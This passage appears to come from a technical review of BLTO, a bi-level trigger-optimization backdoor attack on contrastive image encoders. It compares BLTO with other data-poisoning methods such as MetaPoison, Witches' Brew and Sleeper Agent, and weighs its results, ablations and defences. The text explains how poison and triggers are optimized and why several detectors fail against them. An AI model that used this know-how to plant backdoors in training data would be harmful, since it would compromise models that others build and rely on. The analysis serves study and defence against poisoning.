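BLTO's closest alternating relative is Contrastive Poisoning, the attack by He and colleagues that ruins the encoder with faint noise instead of planting a trigger. Someone might use it, for instance, to stop a company from training on photographs it had no permission to use. The problem is

$$\min_{\theta,\;\|\delta(x)\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}_{CL}\big(f_\theta;\,x+\delta(x)\big),$$

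where $\delta(x)$ is the noise on image $x$ and $\epsilon$ is 8/255. The encoder and the noise minimize the same loss, which looks like an odd way to do damage. It works because the noise offers an easy way to match the two views of an image without learning what the image shows. He and colleagues found that the poisoned encoder gave two views of a poisoned image almost identical embeddings. For clean images, the cosine distance between the views could be as large as 1.

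To update the noise in the sample-wise version, where each image has its own noise, the attacker holds the encoder fixed, computes the gradient of the loss at each pixel, moves the pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss, and clips the result to the budget. The class-wise version uses one pattern per class, so the attacker adds up the gradients of all the images in a class before choosing the direction. This requires labels, even though the victim uses none.

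Alternation loses less in Contrastive Poisoning than in BLTO because both sides of Contrastive Poisoning minimize the same loss. At a minimum for the encoder, the derivative of that loss with respect to the encoder's weights is zero, so the indirect term vanishes and the direct term is the whole hypergradient. BLTO's outer objective is a different function from the contrastive loss, so its derivative with respect to $\theta$ need not vanish when training ends. The success of Contrastive Poisoning is therefore only weak evidence that alternation is good enough for optimizing a trigger.

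BYOL and MoCo v2 need more care, because one of the two views goes through a momentum encoder, the moving-average copy of the main encoder. Ordinary training passes no gradient through the momentum branch. The noise, however, is in both views, so He and colleagues let the gradient for the noise flow back through both branches while they trained the encoder in the usual way. To test the choice, they also made noise with the gradient from the main branch alone, and compared the accuracy of the resulting victims on CIFAR-10:

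| Noise | Victim, same method as attacker | Accuracy, one branch | Accuracy, both branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-wise | MoCo v2 | 74.8% | 55.1% |
| Sample-wise | BYOL | 79.9% | 59.6% |
| Class-wise | MoCo v2 | 71.6% | 61.9% |
| Class-wise | BYOL | 66.7% | 56.9% |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The second branch lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 20.3 percentage points across all twelve comparisons, including those where the victim used a different method from the attacker. These comparisons isolate the effect of omitting part of a gradient, but that part belongs to the direct term, so they don't measure how much BLTO loses by dropping the indirect term.

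Without an attack, linear probes on encoders trained with SimCLR, MoCo v2 and BYOL scored 91.8, 91.8 and 92.2 per cent. The strongest noise reduced these scores to 44.9, 55.1 and 56.9 per cent, whereas random noise of the same size lowered them by less than two points. Noise fitted to individual images transferred poorly between training methods. When the attacker made it with SimCLR, a BYOL victim still scored 85.4 per cent. With class-wise noise made using BYOL, all three kinds of victim scored between 57 and 62 per cent.

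The attack also needs to poison nearly all of the data. With half of the images poisoned, SimCLR's accuracy was 83.7 per cent, and deleting those images would have left it at 85.2. With a fifth poisoned, the noise did no more harm than deleting the images would have. The encoder evidently learns what it needs from the clean images. BLTO can work with 1 per cent of the data poisoned because its attacker only has to add one association to what the encoder learns, without preventing any of that learning.

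### A few unrolled steps

BLTO can leave out the indirect term and still have a gradient because its attacker also alters the test image. In *MetaPoison*, the attacker tries to make a classifier assign a chosen label to one particular photograph, such as calling a parrot a dog, without altering the photograph. The poison affects the outer objective only through the network's weights. The direct term is therefore zero, and an alternating scheme that held the network fixed would have no gradient.

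*MetaPoison* instead looks two training steps ahead. From a surrogate's current weights $\theta_0$, the attacker computes

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta_0;X_p),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta_1;X_p),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss on the clean images together with the poison images $X_p$, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The attacker then measures how badly the network with weights $\theta_2$ misses the attacker's goal, and differentiates that quantity back through both steps to the pixels of $X_p$. This is called unrolling, and it means keeping the intermediate results of both steps in memory.

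*MetaPoison* unrolls only two steps, whereas earlier attacks on deep networks unrolled between 60 and 200, and a complete run in its setting would take about 100,000. To defend this choice, the paper cites a theorem showing that, under mild conditions, the error of a truncated gradient shrinks exponentially with the number of unrolled steps. Numerical errors, however, grow with each further step. The paper also argues that an exact gradient for one random start and one order of the data would overfit to that run.

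The argument about overfitting is persuasive, but the theorem offers limited reassurance because an exponential rate can still be slow. Suppose each training step in the toy case moves $\theta$ a tenth of the way to $1+\psi/2$. Two unrolled steps then capture 19 per cent of the indirect term, and the attacker ends up at $\psi=0.71$ with a score of 0.458, not far above the 0.444 from alternation. Twenty steps capture 88 per cent and bring the score to 0.498. Only experiments can show whether two steps are enough for a real network, and *MetaPoison* shows that two can be enough to steer a classifier.

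*MetaPoison* and BLTO approximate the inner training run in nearly opposite ways. Between poison updates, *MetaPoison* trains its surrogates on clean data, so the poison affects them only during the steps that the attacker unrolls. BLTO trains its surrogate on the poison throughout each inner loop but does not backpropagate through that training. An attacker could combine the two by training the surrogate on poisoned data and unrolling the last few steps of each inner loop.

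*Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes an attack on pretrained models that uses unrolling with an even looser simulation. The attacker controls a model's weights and publishes the model with a backdoor that stays inactive until someone fine-tunes it (trains it further) on their own data. The attacker doesn't know that data, so the inner loop takes $k$ gradient steps on a public stand-in dataset, and the outer loss differentiates through them. These steps are meant to approximate only the direction in which fine-tuning will move the weights. With ImageNet as the stand-in, on each of five other datasets, fewer than 1 per cent of triggered images produced the target class before fine-tuning and more than 99 per cent did afterwards.

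In their ablation on one dataset, removing the bi-level optimization lowered success after fine-tuning only from 99.5 to 94.3 per cent, but raised success before fine-tuning from 0.3 to 85.0 per cent. The simulation therefore mainly kept the backdoor dormant before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is also easier to approximate than the victim's training in BLTO, because it is short and starts from weights that the attacker chose, whereas BLTO's victim starts from random weights.

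### Gradient matching

*MetaPoison* is expensive even with two steps. *Witches' Brew* puts its total work at the equivalent of about 8,900 passes through the training data, because the attacker repeats the unrolling for 24 surrogates at each of 60 poison updates. *Witches' Brew* replaces the simulation with a condition on a single step. Let $g_{\text{adv}}$ be the gradient that would train the network to give the chosen photograph the attacker's label. The attacker can't put that mislabelled photograph into the training set, but can alter other images so that their ordinary training gradient $g_p$ points the same way. The quantity to minimize is

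$$\mathcal{B}=1-\frac{\langle g_{\text{adv}},\,g_p\rangle}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g_p\|},$$

one minus the cosine similarity of the two gradients. A victim who trains on the poison then also takes steps towards the attacker's goal.

This is closely related to unrolling. Take one training step with learning rate $\eta$ on a loss $\mathcal{L}$, and ask how the poison affects an attacker's loss $\mathcal{A}$ after it. The derivative with respect to the poison is

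$$-\eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial X_p}\big\langle \nabla_\theta\mathcal{A},\ \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta_0;X_p)\big\rangle,$$

with $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{A}$, the gradient after the step, held constant. Making $\mathcal{A}$ smaller therefore means making the inner product of the two gradients larger. Gradient matching divides by their lengths, which vary greatly over a training run, and so keeps only the direction.

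The approximation saves a lot of computation because the attacker needs one network trained on clean data, never updates it, and computes gradients only on the poison images. Random crops, shifts and flips at each step make the poison survive the victim's augmentations, much as in BLTO's outer loop. The attack compromised a ResNet-34 trained on the full ImageNet dataset by changing 0.1 per cent of the training images, by at most 8 intensity levels per pixel.

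*Witches' Brew* also includes a theorem that explains why ordinary training can lower the attacker's loss. Each training step does so if the training gradient stays aligned with the attacker's gradient and the learning rate is small enough relative to that alignment. But the alignment has to hold along the path the victim's network takes during training, and the attacker optimizes it only at the weights of a trained clean network, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the attack will work.

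*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) applied gradient matching to backdoors. Its poisoned training images don't contain the trigger, which makes them harder to spot by eye. It was the first hidden-trigger attack that worked on networks trained from scratch. The attacker selects which images to poison and retrains the network while crafting the poison, so some gradients come from a network that has already trained on poisoned images. Sleeper Agent therefore combines an estimate of the indirect term with the kind of adaptation that BLTO gets from its inner loop.

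BLTO's generator update could in principle include the same estimate. The attacker would compute the direction in which the encoder's weights should move to bring triggered cat images closer to truck images, and reward the generator when the contrastive gradient from the poisoned truck images pushes the weights in that direction. The extra computation per update would be a second derivative on a batch of truck images.

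### Implicit differentiation

If training ends exactly at a minimum of the training loss, an attacker can find the effect of the poison on that minimum without following the path to it. At a minimum the gradient $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\theta$ is zero, and it has to stay zero when $\psi$ changes slightly. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\psi}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta\,\partial\psi}.$$

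The matrix in brackets, the Hessian, gives the curvature of the loss in each direction around the minimum. (Engstrom and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, but the derivation requires it.) For the toy case, the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1-\psi/2)^2$ has a Hessian of 1 and a mixed derivative of $-1/2$, so the formula gives 1/2, which is correct.

For an encoder the size of ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, the Hessian has more than a hundred trillion entries. Practical methods approximate its inverse, usually losing some accuracy. The formula is also reliable only when the loss has a single well-defined minimum, which is not guaranteed for deep networks. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues add that attacks of this kind must train the model to convergence before computing each hypergradient. Their own attack, on linear regression and feed-forward neural networks, stops the inner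 training early and differentiates back through the steps taken.

SimSiam adds another difficulty because its loss is lowest when the encoder collapses. Read literally, the constraint in BLTO's bi-level problem therefore requires a useless encoder. The stop-gradient changes the updates, so real training converges to a point that is not a minimum of the full loss. An attacker would have to apply implicit differentiation to the fixed point of these altered updates, for which the Hessian would no longer be the right matrix.

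### Differentiating through the whole run

Training is a long sequence of differentiable operations, so an exact hypergradient exists in principle. Engstrom and colleagues describe a run as a series of states, $s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t,z)$. Here $s_t$ holds the weights and the optimizer's running averages after step $t$, $h_t$ is the update, and $z$ is whatever the attacker controls, such as the pixels of the poison. If $\phi$ is the score of the finished model, then

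$$\frac{d\phi}{dz}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial s_t}\cdot\frac{\partial h_{t-1}(s_{t-1},z)}{\partial z}.$$

Each term multiplies the effect of the poison on one update by the effect of the resulting state on the final score. The sum is the indirect term because $\phi$ depends on $z$ only through the trained model. BLTO's attacker would add the direct term.

The calculation needs the states in reverse order, so they have to be stored. Ordinary automatic differentiation, which saves the result of every operation, would need terabytes even for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Saving only the state after each step takes less space, but still too much for long runs. For a ResNet-18 trained with momentum, one state takes about 90 megabytes, so 10,000 would take about 900 gigabytes.

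Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and recomputes the rest. This works if training is deterministic, with the data order, augmentations and all other random choices fixed in advance. REPLAY divides the run into $k$ segments and saves the state at the start of each. Starting with the last segment, it reruns the segment, saves $k$ evenly spaced states, and keeps subdividing until it holds $k$ consecutive states in memory. It differentiates through those, deletes them and moves to the preceding stretch. For a run of $T$ steps, this takes about $k\log_k T$ stored states and $1+\log_k T$ training runs. With $T=10{,}000$ and $k=10$, that is 40 states, or under 4 gigabytes for the ResNet-18, and 5 runs. This doesn't include the differentiation itself, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass.

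When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training, the exact gradients it computed were often infinite and generally useless for optimization. The gradients were correct, but the function was very jagged. A small change to the data could lead training to quite different weights, so the slope at one point did not predict how the function would behave a short distance away.

They therefore looked for training procedures that are "metasmooth", meaning that the trained weights respond steadily to small changes in the data. Their test trains a network three times, on the original data and on data shifted by one and then two equal steps in a random direction. It then checks whether each weight moved the same way both times:

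$$\hat S=\sum_i \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\theta^{(1)}_i-\theta^{(0)}_i\big)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\theta^{(2)}_i-\theta^{(1)}_i\big),\qquad d_i=\big|\theta^{(2)}_i-\theta^{(0)}_i\big|.$$

The superscripts count the steps, and weights that moved further contribute more to the score. A score of 1 means that every weight kept moving in the same direction. Ordinary training of a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 scored poorly. Three changes raised the score, with a small loss of accuracy: widening the layers, scaling down the final output, and placing batch normalization (which rescales the values passing through a layer) before each nonlinearity instead of after it. The score also predicted how well hypergradients worked for optimizing the training data.

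Engstrom and colleagues used a metasmooth training procedure to try to lower a supervised classifier's accuracy on all CIFAR-10 test images by replacing 1,000 of its 40,000 training images. Accuracy fell from 92 to 78 per cent, while the best earlier attack lowered it only to 91. This is strong evidence of the value of following training to its end, because attackers had found this goal very hard to achieve with approximations that need less compute. The poison also worked on an ordinary, non-metasmooth version of the same training, where accuracy dropped from 92.8 to 82.6 per cent. This matters because a real attacker can't choose a smooth training procedure for the victim.

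The result doesn't transfer directly to BLTO because the attack targeted supervised learning, could change labels as well as images, and limited perturbations only to the normal range of pixel values. But the result does answer the concern in *MetaPoison* that exact gradients overfit to one training run. Engstrom and colleagues trained a new network from a random start, on freshly shuffled data, for each update of the poison, so each gradient was exact for its own run while the updates together sampled many runs.

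The method can also work with contrastive losses. Engstrom and colleagues used hypergradients to choose training data for CLIP, a model that learns by matching images with their captions. CLIP's loss compares each pair with the others in its batch, so adding one pair changes the loss on the rest. They rewrote the loss to account for this. On a standard benchmark for data selection, their method improved on the previous best by about as much as the previous best had improved on no selection. They measured the effect of changing the data at a single step, 2,800 of 3,125, so their gradients had to pass back through only about the last tenth of training.

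If the trigger is present from the start of training, the attacker would have to differentiate through the whole run. One of Sun and colleagues' SimCLR victims trained for 800 passes through CIFAR-10, which is about 78,000 steps at their default batch size of 512. With $k=10$, REPLAY would need about 49 stored states and six full training runs to compute the hypergradient for a single generator update. A shorter surrogate run would reduce the computation but bring back part of the approximation. With SimSiam or BYOL, the attacker would also face a version of the problem that He and colleagues solved by using both branches. The stop-gradient is correct when computing the encoder's update, but software that applies it again when differentiating that update will miss part of the poison's influence.

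## How well does the optimized trigger work, and which parts of the method matter?

Sun and colleagues tested BLTO on three datasets, with one target class in each: truck on CIFAR-10, apple on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and nautilus on ImageNet-100. They used their default poisoning rate of 1 per cent, budget of 8/255 and nearest-neighbour classifier. They trained the surrogate with SimSiam, using a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets and the deeper ResNet-34 on ImageNet-100. They trained the victims with SimCLR, BYOL or SimSiam. The table gives the attack success rates.

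| Dataset | Trigger | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No poison | 9.97% | 10.37% | 10.09% |
| | Patch | 20.81% | 17.04% | 12.89% |
| | CTRL | 32.18% | 23.88% | 34.76% |
| | BLTO | 91.27% | 94.78% | 84.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | No poison | 1.12% | 0.89% | 0.98% |
| | Patch | 33.61% | 41.58% | 10.17% |
| | CTRL | 53.49% | 85.67% | 64.98% |
| | BLTO | 90.38% | 92.13% | 86.21% |
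| ImageNet-100 | No poison | 1.10% | 0.98% | 1.03% |
| | Patch | 6.20% | 13.86% | 13.10% |
| | CTRL | 46.58% | 43.16% | 35.62% |
| | BLTO | 96.45% | 99.82% | 98.58% |

BLTO beat both fixed triggers in all nine combinations of dataset and training method. CTRL came closest with BYOL on CIFAR-100, 6.5 points behind. Poisoning with BLTO barely affected clean accuracy, which fell by about one point for SimSiam on CIFAR-10 and changed by less than 0.4 points everywhere else. Without poisoning, the attack success rates match the target class's share of the test images, a tenth on CIFAR-10 and a hundredth on the other two datasets, but Sun and colleagues do not say which trigger they used for these measurements.

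CTRL did much better on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, even though both datasets contained 500 poisoned images. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so every apple in the victim's data had a trigger, compared with 10% of the trucks in CIFAR-10. Without any clean apples, an encoder can't learn that CTRL's ripple isn't part of the fruit. BLTO's success hardly differed between the two datasets, so it seems to work even when a much smaller share of the class is poisoned.

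Sun and colleagues also varied the perturbation budget and the poisoning rate separately, against a BYOL victim on CIFAR-10, and attack success rose with each. If BLTO behaves like CTRL, increasing the budget will eventually stop helping. In their comparison of backdoors with and without labels, Li and colleagues gradually strengthened a CTRL-type ripple and saw success climb to 100 per cent and then drop quickly. They think that a ripple that is too strong hides the features of the target class, which the encoder needs to connect the ripple with that class.

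With one target class per dataset and no error bars, the table can't show how much success depends on the class or varies between runs. Later work is somewhat reassuring. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, which reran six attacks in a common framework, rates BLTO's sensitivity to the dataset and the training method as low. In *DEFUSE*, a paper on detecting triggered images, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) targeted the lorikeet class on ImageNet-100, poisoned half as many images, and used a SimSiam victim trained on blurred images. BLTO still succeeded 87.2 per cent of the time, although Chen and colleagues had measured only 31.6 per cent for a similar victim in 2025.

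### The low figures for CTRL

BLTO's large lead on CIFAR-10 is partly due to CTRL's poor result there. Sun and colleagues measured 32.18 per cent for CTRL with SimCLR, whereas Li and colleagues measured 98.3 per cent with a trigger of the same type. A simple setup mistake seems unlikely, since Ting Wang co-wrote both the CTRL and BLTO papers.

Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to their more accurate encoders, which reach about 90 per cent on CIFAR-10, close to the 90.6 per cent in the original SimCLR paper. The encoder in the CTRL paper reached 80.2 per cent. Sun and colleagues argue that a real victim would prefer the training setup that gives the better encoder, which would make their lower CTRL figures more realistic.

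Higher accuracy alone can't weaken a trigger, so some difference in training must explain the result. According to the BLTO paper's appendix, its SimCLR and BYOL code follows CTRL's public code, so the difference is probably in settings such as the length of training. In one of the paper's experiments, the SimCLR victim trained for 800 epochs (passes through the data). Li and colleagues instead chose the number of epochs to make encoders trained with and without labels about equally accurate, and their SimCLR encoder reached 82.1 per cent accuracy. Their BYOL encoder was the most accurate of the three they tried on CIFAR-10, at 85.6 per cent, and CTRL did worst against it, at 61.5 per cent.

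Other results fit the accuracy explanation poorly. *DIFT*, a 2026 defence paper by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, reports 99.0 per cent success for CTRL on a SimCLR encoder with 87.4 per cent accuracy. The ripple may have been stronger, but the attack clearly worked on an encoder nearly as accurate as those in the BLTO paper. On ImageNet-100, the BLTO paper's encoders were far more accurate than those of Li and colleagues (71 to 77 per cent against 44 to 49), yet CTRL's success was similar in both papers (36 to 47 per cent against 42 to 48). The comparison with CTRL is therefore more dependable on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10.

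A further table in the BLTO paper, for victims trained with MoCo on CIFAR-10, should help but has errors of its own:

| MoCo victim | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 85.41% | 90.88% |
| Patch | 90.10% | 91.27% |
| CTRL | 90.03% | 95.54% |
| BLTO | 89.42% | 96.84% |

The 90.88 per cent success rate without poison looks like a copying error. That number and both numbers in the patch row also appear in the paper's table of results for different batch sizes. If the CTRL row is correct, CTRL worked almost as well as BLTO on an encoder with 90 per cent accuracy, which contradicts the explanation for CTRL's low figures elsewhere. If the CTRL row is also wrong, the paper has no usable comparison for MoCo.

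### Removing each loop

Sun and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by removing the inner and outer loops one at a time and attacking three kinds of victim on CIFAR-10.

| Optimization | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both loops | 91.27% | 97.17% | 84.63% |
| Outer loop only | 71.98% | 60.13% | 17.44% |
| Inner loop only | 12.84% | 11.97% | 12.01% |

Without the outer loop, the generator keeps its random starting weights and adds an arbitrary faint pattern to each image. The attack's success rate was barely above the 10 per cent that the same paper reports for unpoisoned encoders, so adding arbitrary faint, image-specific patterns to 500 truck images achieves almost nothing.

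Without the inner loop, the generator learns to move triggered images towards trucks, but the surrogate does not train on the poison. The attack lost 19 points against SimCLR, 37 against BYOL and 67 against SimSiam. Sun and colleagues don't explain why the loss was so uneven, beyond calling the outer-only attack volatile. The surrogate trains with SimSiam, so the inner loop may help most when the victim uses the same method as the surrogate, but one surrogate method isn't enough to show that.

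Another experiment in the appendix shows a similar pattern. Narcissus is an attack for labelled data that optimizes a single fixed pattern against an already trained classifier, so it doesn't simulate training on the poison either. With a budget of 32/255, four times BLTO's, it succeeded 73.01 per cent of the time against SimCLR, 58.64 per cent against BYOL and 3.48 per cent against SimSiam. The victims' accuracies suggest that this was also on CIFAR-10. Two different attacks that skip the simulation work moderately well on SimCLR and BYOL but fail on SimSiam, so the low SimSiam figure in the ablation is less likely to be an accident of one run.

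The ablation is good evidence that simulating training helps, but it doesn't show which part of the simulation helps. Sun and colleagues don't specify which encoder the outer loop used after they removed the inner loop. If the encoder had random weights, they removed all of the surrogate's training. If it had finished training on clean images, they removed only its exposure to the poison and its gradual change from round to round. A fourth version, in which the surrogate trains on clean images but still alternates with the generator, would show how much of the benefit comes from exposure to the poison. Huynh and colleagues' comparison of COMBAT with a fixed, clean classifier came closer to this.

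The ablation also doesn't show what the indirect term of the hypergradient would add, because all three versions leave it out. In the toy case, the ablation would correspond roughly to comparing optimization against a clean encoder with alternating optimization. How far BLTO falls short of the best possible trigger remains unknown.

The BYOL figure with both loops, 97.17 per cent, also differs from the 94.78 per cent in the main results, though the experiment appears to be the same. If these are two separate runs, success can vary by at least 2.4 points from run to run. That variation is too small to explain the ablation results, where removing a loop lowers success by at least 19 points, but differences of a point or two anywhere in the paper may not be meaningful.

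### Where the triggered images land

To check whether triggered images really end up near trucks, Sun and colleagues trained SimCLR victims on CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs and measured a normalized similarity after each one:

$$S_N=\frac{\mathcal{S}(C_{bd},C_{tgt})}{\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\mathcal{S}(C_{bd},C_k)}.$$

$C_k$ is the average embedding of the clean images in class $k$, $C_{tgt}$ is the average for the trucks, and $C_{bd}$ is the average for the training images after the attacker adds the trigger. $\mathcal{S}$ is cosine similarity. A ratio of 1 means that the triggered images are no closer to trucks than to an average class. If their similarity to trucks is 0.8 and their average similarity to all ten classes is 0.4, the ratio is 2. Dividing by the average guards against a misleading result when an encoder gives all images rather similar embeddings.

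BLTO's triggered images reached a high normalized similarity to trucks, while those with the patch or the CTRL ripple did not at any point in training. Attack success followed the same pattern. The fixed triggers therefore fail at the encoder, which never embeds their images close to the trucks, but this doesn't explain why they fail. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels images by the closeness of their embeddings, so similarity to trucks and attack success are almost bound to rise together. Comparing centres also doesn't show how widely the triggered images scatter. To show this, Sun and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, in which BLTO's triggered images overlap with the cluster of trucks.

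The appendix gives the SimCLR temperature in this experiment as 0.2, but a separate table lists BLTO's success rate at that temperature as only 12.22 per cent. Unless the two experiments differ in some way the paper doesn't mention, one of the temperatures must be wrong.

### Alignment and uniformity

Sun and colleagues argue that BLTO succeeds because its triggers make better use of alignment and suffer less from uniformity. They tracked both on the poisoned images alone. In Wang and Isola's standard definitions, with all embeddings scaled to length 1, the two losses are

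$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}=\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{-2\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2},$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are two views of one image and $x$ and $y$ are different images. Alignment loss is low when the encoder gives both views of a poisoned truck nearly the same embedding. Uniformity loss is low when different poisoned trucks are far apart, and rises to its maximum of zero if they all coincide.

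Under BLTO, the poisoned truck images had a lower alignment loss than under either fixed trigger, meaning the encoder placed views of the same image closer together. They also had a clearly higher uniformity loss, meaning it packed the different images more tightly. The pattern was similar for SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam.

The measurements show that BLTO's poisoned trucks stay tightly packed, even though SimCLR should push them apart harder than it would widely scattered ones. That result doesn't quite support the idea that image-specific triggers give training less cause to push the poisoned images apart. Uniformity acts on embeddings, not pixels, and SimCLR pushes hardest on embeddings that are already close together. With about five poisoned trucks in a batch of 512, it compares each view of one with about eight views of the others and about a thousand clean views. At a temperature of 0.2,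 a view with a similarity of 1 has about 150 times the weight of one with a similarity of 0, so those eight could outweigh all the rest.

Tight packing could also be a result of the attack's success rather than its cause. Any trigger that strongly influences the embedding will make the embeddings of images that carry it more alike. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* reports that triggered images cluster together whatever they originally showed, even when an attack has a low success rate. So clustering alone isn't enough for an attack to succeed, because the cluster also has to be in the right part of the embedding space.

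In a 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues tracked the success rate of the CorruptEncoder attack during training. The attack combines an object from the target class, a background and a patch trigger in one picture, arranged so that random crops often separate the object from the trigger. On ImageNet-100, its success rate reached 60 to 80 per cent within the first 50 to 100 epochs for both MoCo v2 and BYOL, then often declined. By the end of training, it was 55.1 per cent for MoCo v2 and 20.4 per cent for BYOL. CTRL followed a similar course on CIFAR-10.

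The encoder learns the link and then partly loses it. This decline supports the uniformity account, which Chen and colleagues favour, better than a single measurement at the end of training would. It might also help explain CTRL's low success in the BLTO paper, if those victims trained for longer. But an encoder also gets better at recognizing ordinary objects as training continues, so a panda's own features could come to outweigh the trigger even without the effect of uniformity. Repeating the runs with a weaker uniformity term, and checking whether the decline disappears, would separate the two explanations.

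### The blur test

The evidence on augmentations is more direct, because Sun and colleagues trained SimSiam victims on ImageNet-100 with and without blur and measured the effect.

| Trigger | Success without blur | Success with blur |
|---|---|---|
| BLTO | 98.58% | 99.13% |
| CTRL | 35.62% | 1.04% |

With blur, CTRL's success fell to chance level for 100 classes. Chen and colleagues found a large but less complete drop on CIFAR-10, where CTRL's success rate fell from 81.1 per cent against a SimCLR victim trained without blur to 22.0 per cent against one trained with it. BLTO's success rose slightly with blur, but the gain is smaller than the unexplained difference between the two BYOL figures, so it probably means nothing.

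Sun and colleagues conclude from this result that a trigger needs bi-level optimization to survive augmentations, but the experiment doesn't establish this because CTRL and BLTO differ in many other ways. Optimizing the trigger under blur may have helped, but so may the design of the generator. If BLTO keeps the slight blur that Naseer and colleagues apply to the generator's output, the victim's blur would remove little of the trigger, however the attacker optimized it. The experiment lacks a comparison with a generator optimized without blur and then tested on a victim that uses it.

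### Defences

Sun and colleagues tested three defences that try to remove the backdoor from a trained encoder. They used CIFAR-10, where the attack succeeded 90.33 per cent of the time without a defence. I-BAU, a form of adversarial training, lowered success the most, to 56.87 per cent, but also cut clean accuracy from 90.97 to 80.26 per cent. Distillation, which trains a new encoder to copy the suspect one on clean images, left success at 81.08 per cent, and CLP, which prunes suspicious neurons, left it at 87.57 per cent. I-BAU and distillation both used the entire clean CIFAR-10 training set. A defender with that much clean data could train a new encoder instead, so a realistic defender would have less data and might do worse.

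Several detectors also failed. Neural Cleanse and SSL-Cleanse look for an unusually small change that would make a model assign every kind of image to one class. Their anomaly scores for BLTO were 1.34 and 1.56, below the usual detection threshold of 2. ASSET, which tries to separate poisoned training images from clean ones, flagged 5.39 per cent of the poisoned images and 32.17 per cent of the clean ones, which is worse than flagging at random.

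Newer detectors have had more success. DEFUSE (Chen et al., 2026) trains an image generator to reconstruct a picture from its embedding. If the embedding of a triggered cat image lies among those of trucks, the reconstruction should look like a truck, and a second, trusted encoder can detect the mismatch with the original. Against BLTO, DEFUSE caught 86.8 per cent of triggered images, and 81.4 per cent of the images it flagged had a trigger. Its overall score (the area under the precision-recall curve) was 0.88, compared with 0.72 for the older detector DECREE and close to 0.5 for DBCL and DeDe.

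Those scores near 0.5 suggest that half of the test images had triggers. If so, DEFUSE also flagged about a fifth of the clean images. In a collection where only 1 per cent of images have triggers, about 96 per cent of the images it flagged would then be clean. Chen and colleagues ran a test with 1 per cent poison, but did not include BLTO. In that test, DEFUSE found 43.8 per cent of the images poisoned with the patch trigger, and removing them lowered the attack's success only from 51.2 to 49.1 per cent. Adding a classifier that used 10,000 clean images raised the share found to 99.8 per cent and lowered the attack's success to 0.1 per cent.

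Zhu and colleagues tested their defence, DIFT, on CTRL, the patch attack and CorruptEncoder, but not on BLTO. During training, DIFT looks for groups of images with unusually tightly packed embeddings, trains the encoder to spread those embeddings out, and then continues without the suspect images. Against CTRL with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack's success rate from 99.0 to 2.0 per cent and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. The embeddings of BLTO's poisoned truck images are even more tightly packed than those of CTRL's, so this kind of defence may find them especially easily.

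## Does the trigger work because the encoder was poisoned?

An attack success rate measures how often triggered images are classified as the target class, but it doesn't explain why. BLTO's triggered images may be classified as trucks because the poison trained the victim's encoder to link the trigger with trucks. But the trigger might also resemble a truck closely enough to cause the same error in encoders trained without the poison. The triggered images would then be ordinary adversarial examples, and the attack would not need a backdoor.

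The difference matters for defence because removing poisoned images can guard against a backdoor but does nothing against adversarial examples. An attacker using adversarial examples only needs to alter images at test time, without poisoning the training data. To separate the two explanations, researchers need the clean-encoder baseline, which is the attack success rate of the same trigger on an encoder trained without poison.

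### Why the optimization may produce adversarial examples

BLTO's outer objective rewards the generator for moving triggered images closer to trucks, regardless of the cause. Suppose trigger A gives a cat image a similarity of 0.8 to trucks in every encoder, while trigger B gives it 0.8 in a poisoned encoder and 0.1 in a clean one. Once the surrogate has learned to associate the trigger with trucks, A and B get the same score, although only B depends on a backdoor. Restarting the surrogate may even favour A, because A starts to work as soon as the new surrogate can recognize trucks, while B doesn't work until the surrogate has learned the association again.

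The generator update also leaves out the poison's effect on the surrogate's training. Each update therefore only trains the generator to alter a cat image so that the current encoder represents it as a truck, which is how adversarial examples are made. Huynh and colleagues had the same problem with COMBAT, whose trigger worked on clean classifiers until they added a penalty to prevent this. BLTO has no such penalty.

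The source of BLTO's generator points the same way. Naseer and colleagues used this generator design, which earlier adversarial attacks had also used, in a method called TTP, short for transferable targeted perturbations. TTP tries to make networks the attacker has never seen assign images to a chosen class. The attacker trains the generator against a frozen network that has learned from clean data. This network turns a batch of altered images and a batch of target-class images into vectors, and a further step converts these into probability distributions $P'$ and $Q$. The generator then minimizes

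$$D_{KL}(P'\,\|\,Q)+D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P'),$$

where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match. Further terms repeat this for augmented images and match the similarities between images within each batch. BLTO's outer loop uses cosine similarity instead, but it has the same aim. On ImageNet-100 it even uses as many target-class images as TTP does, 1,300.

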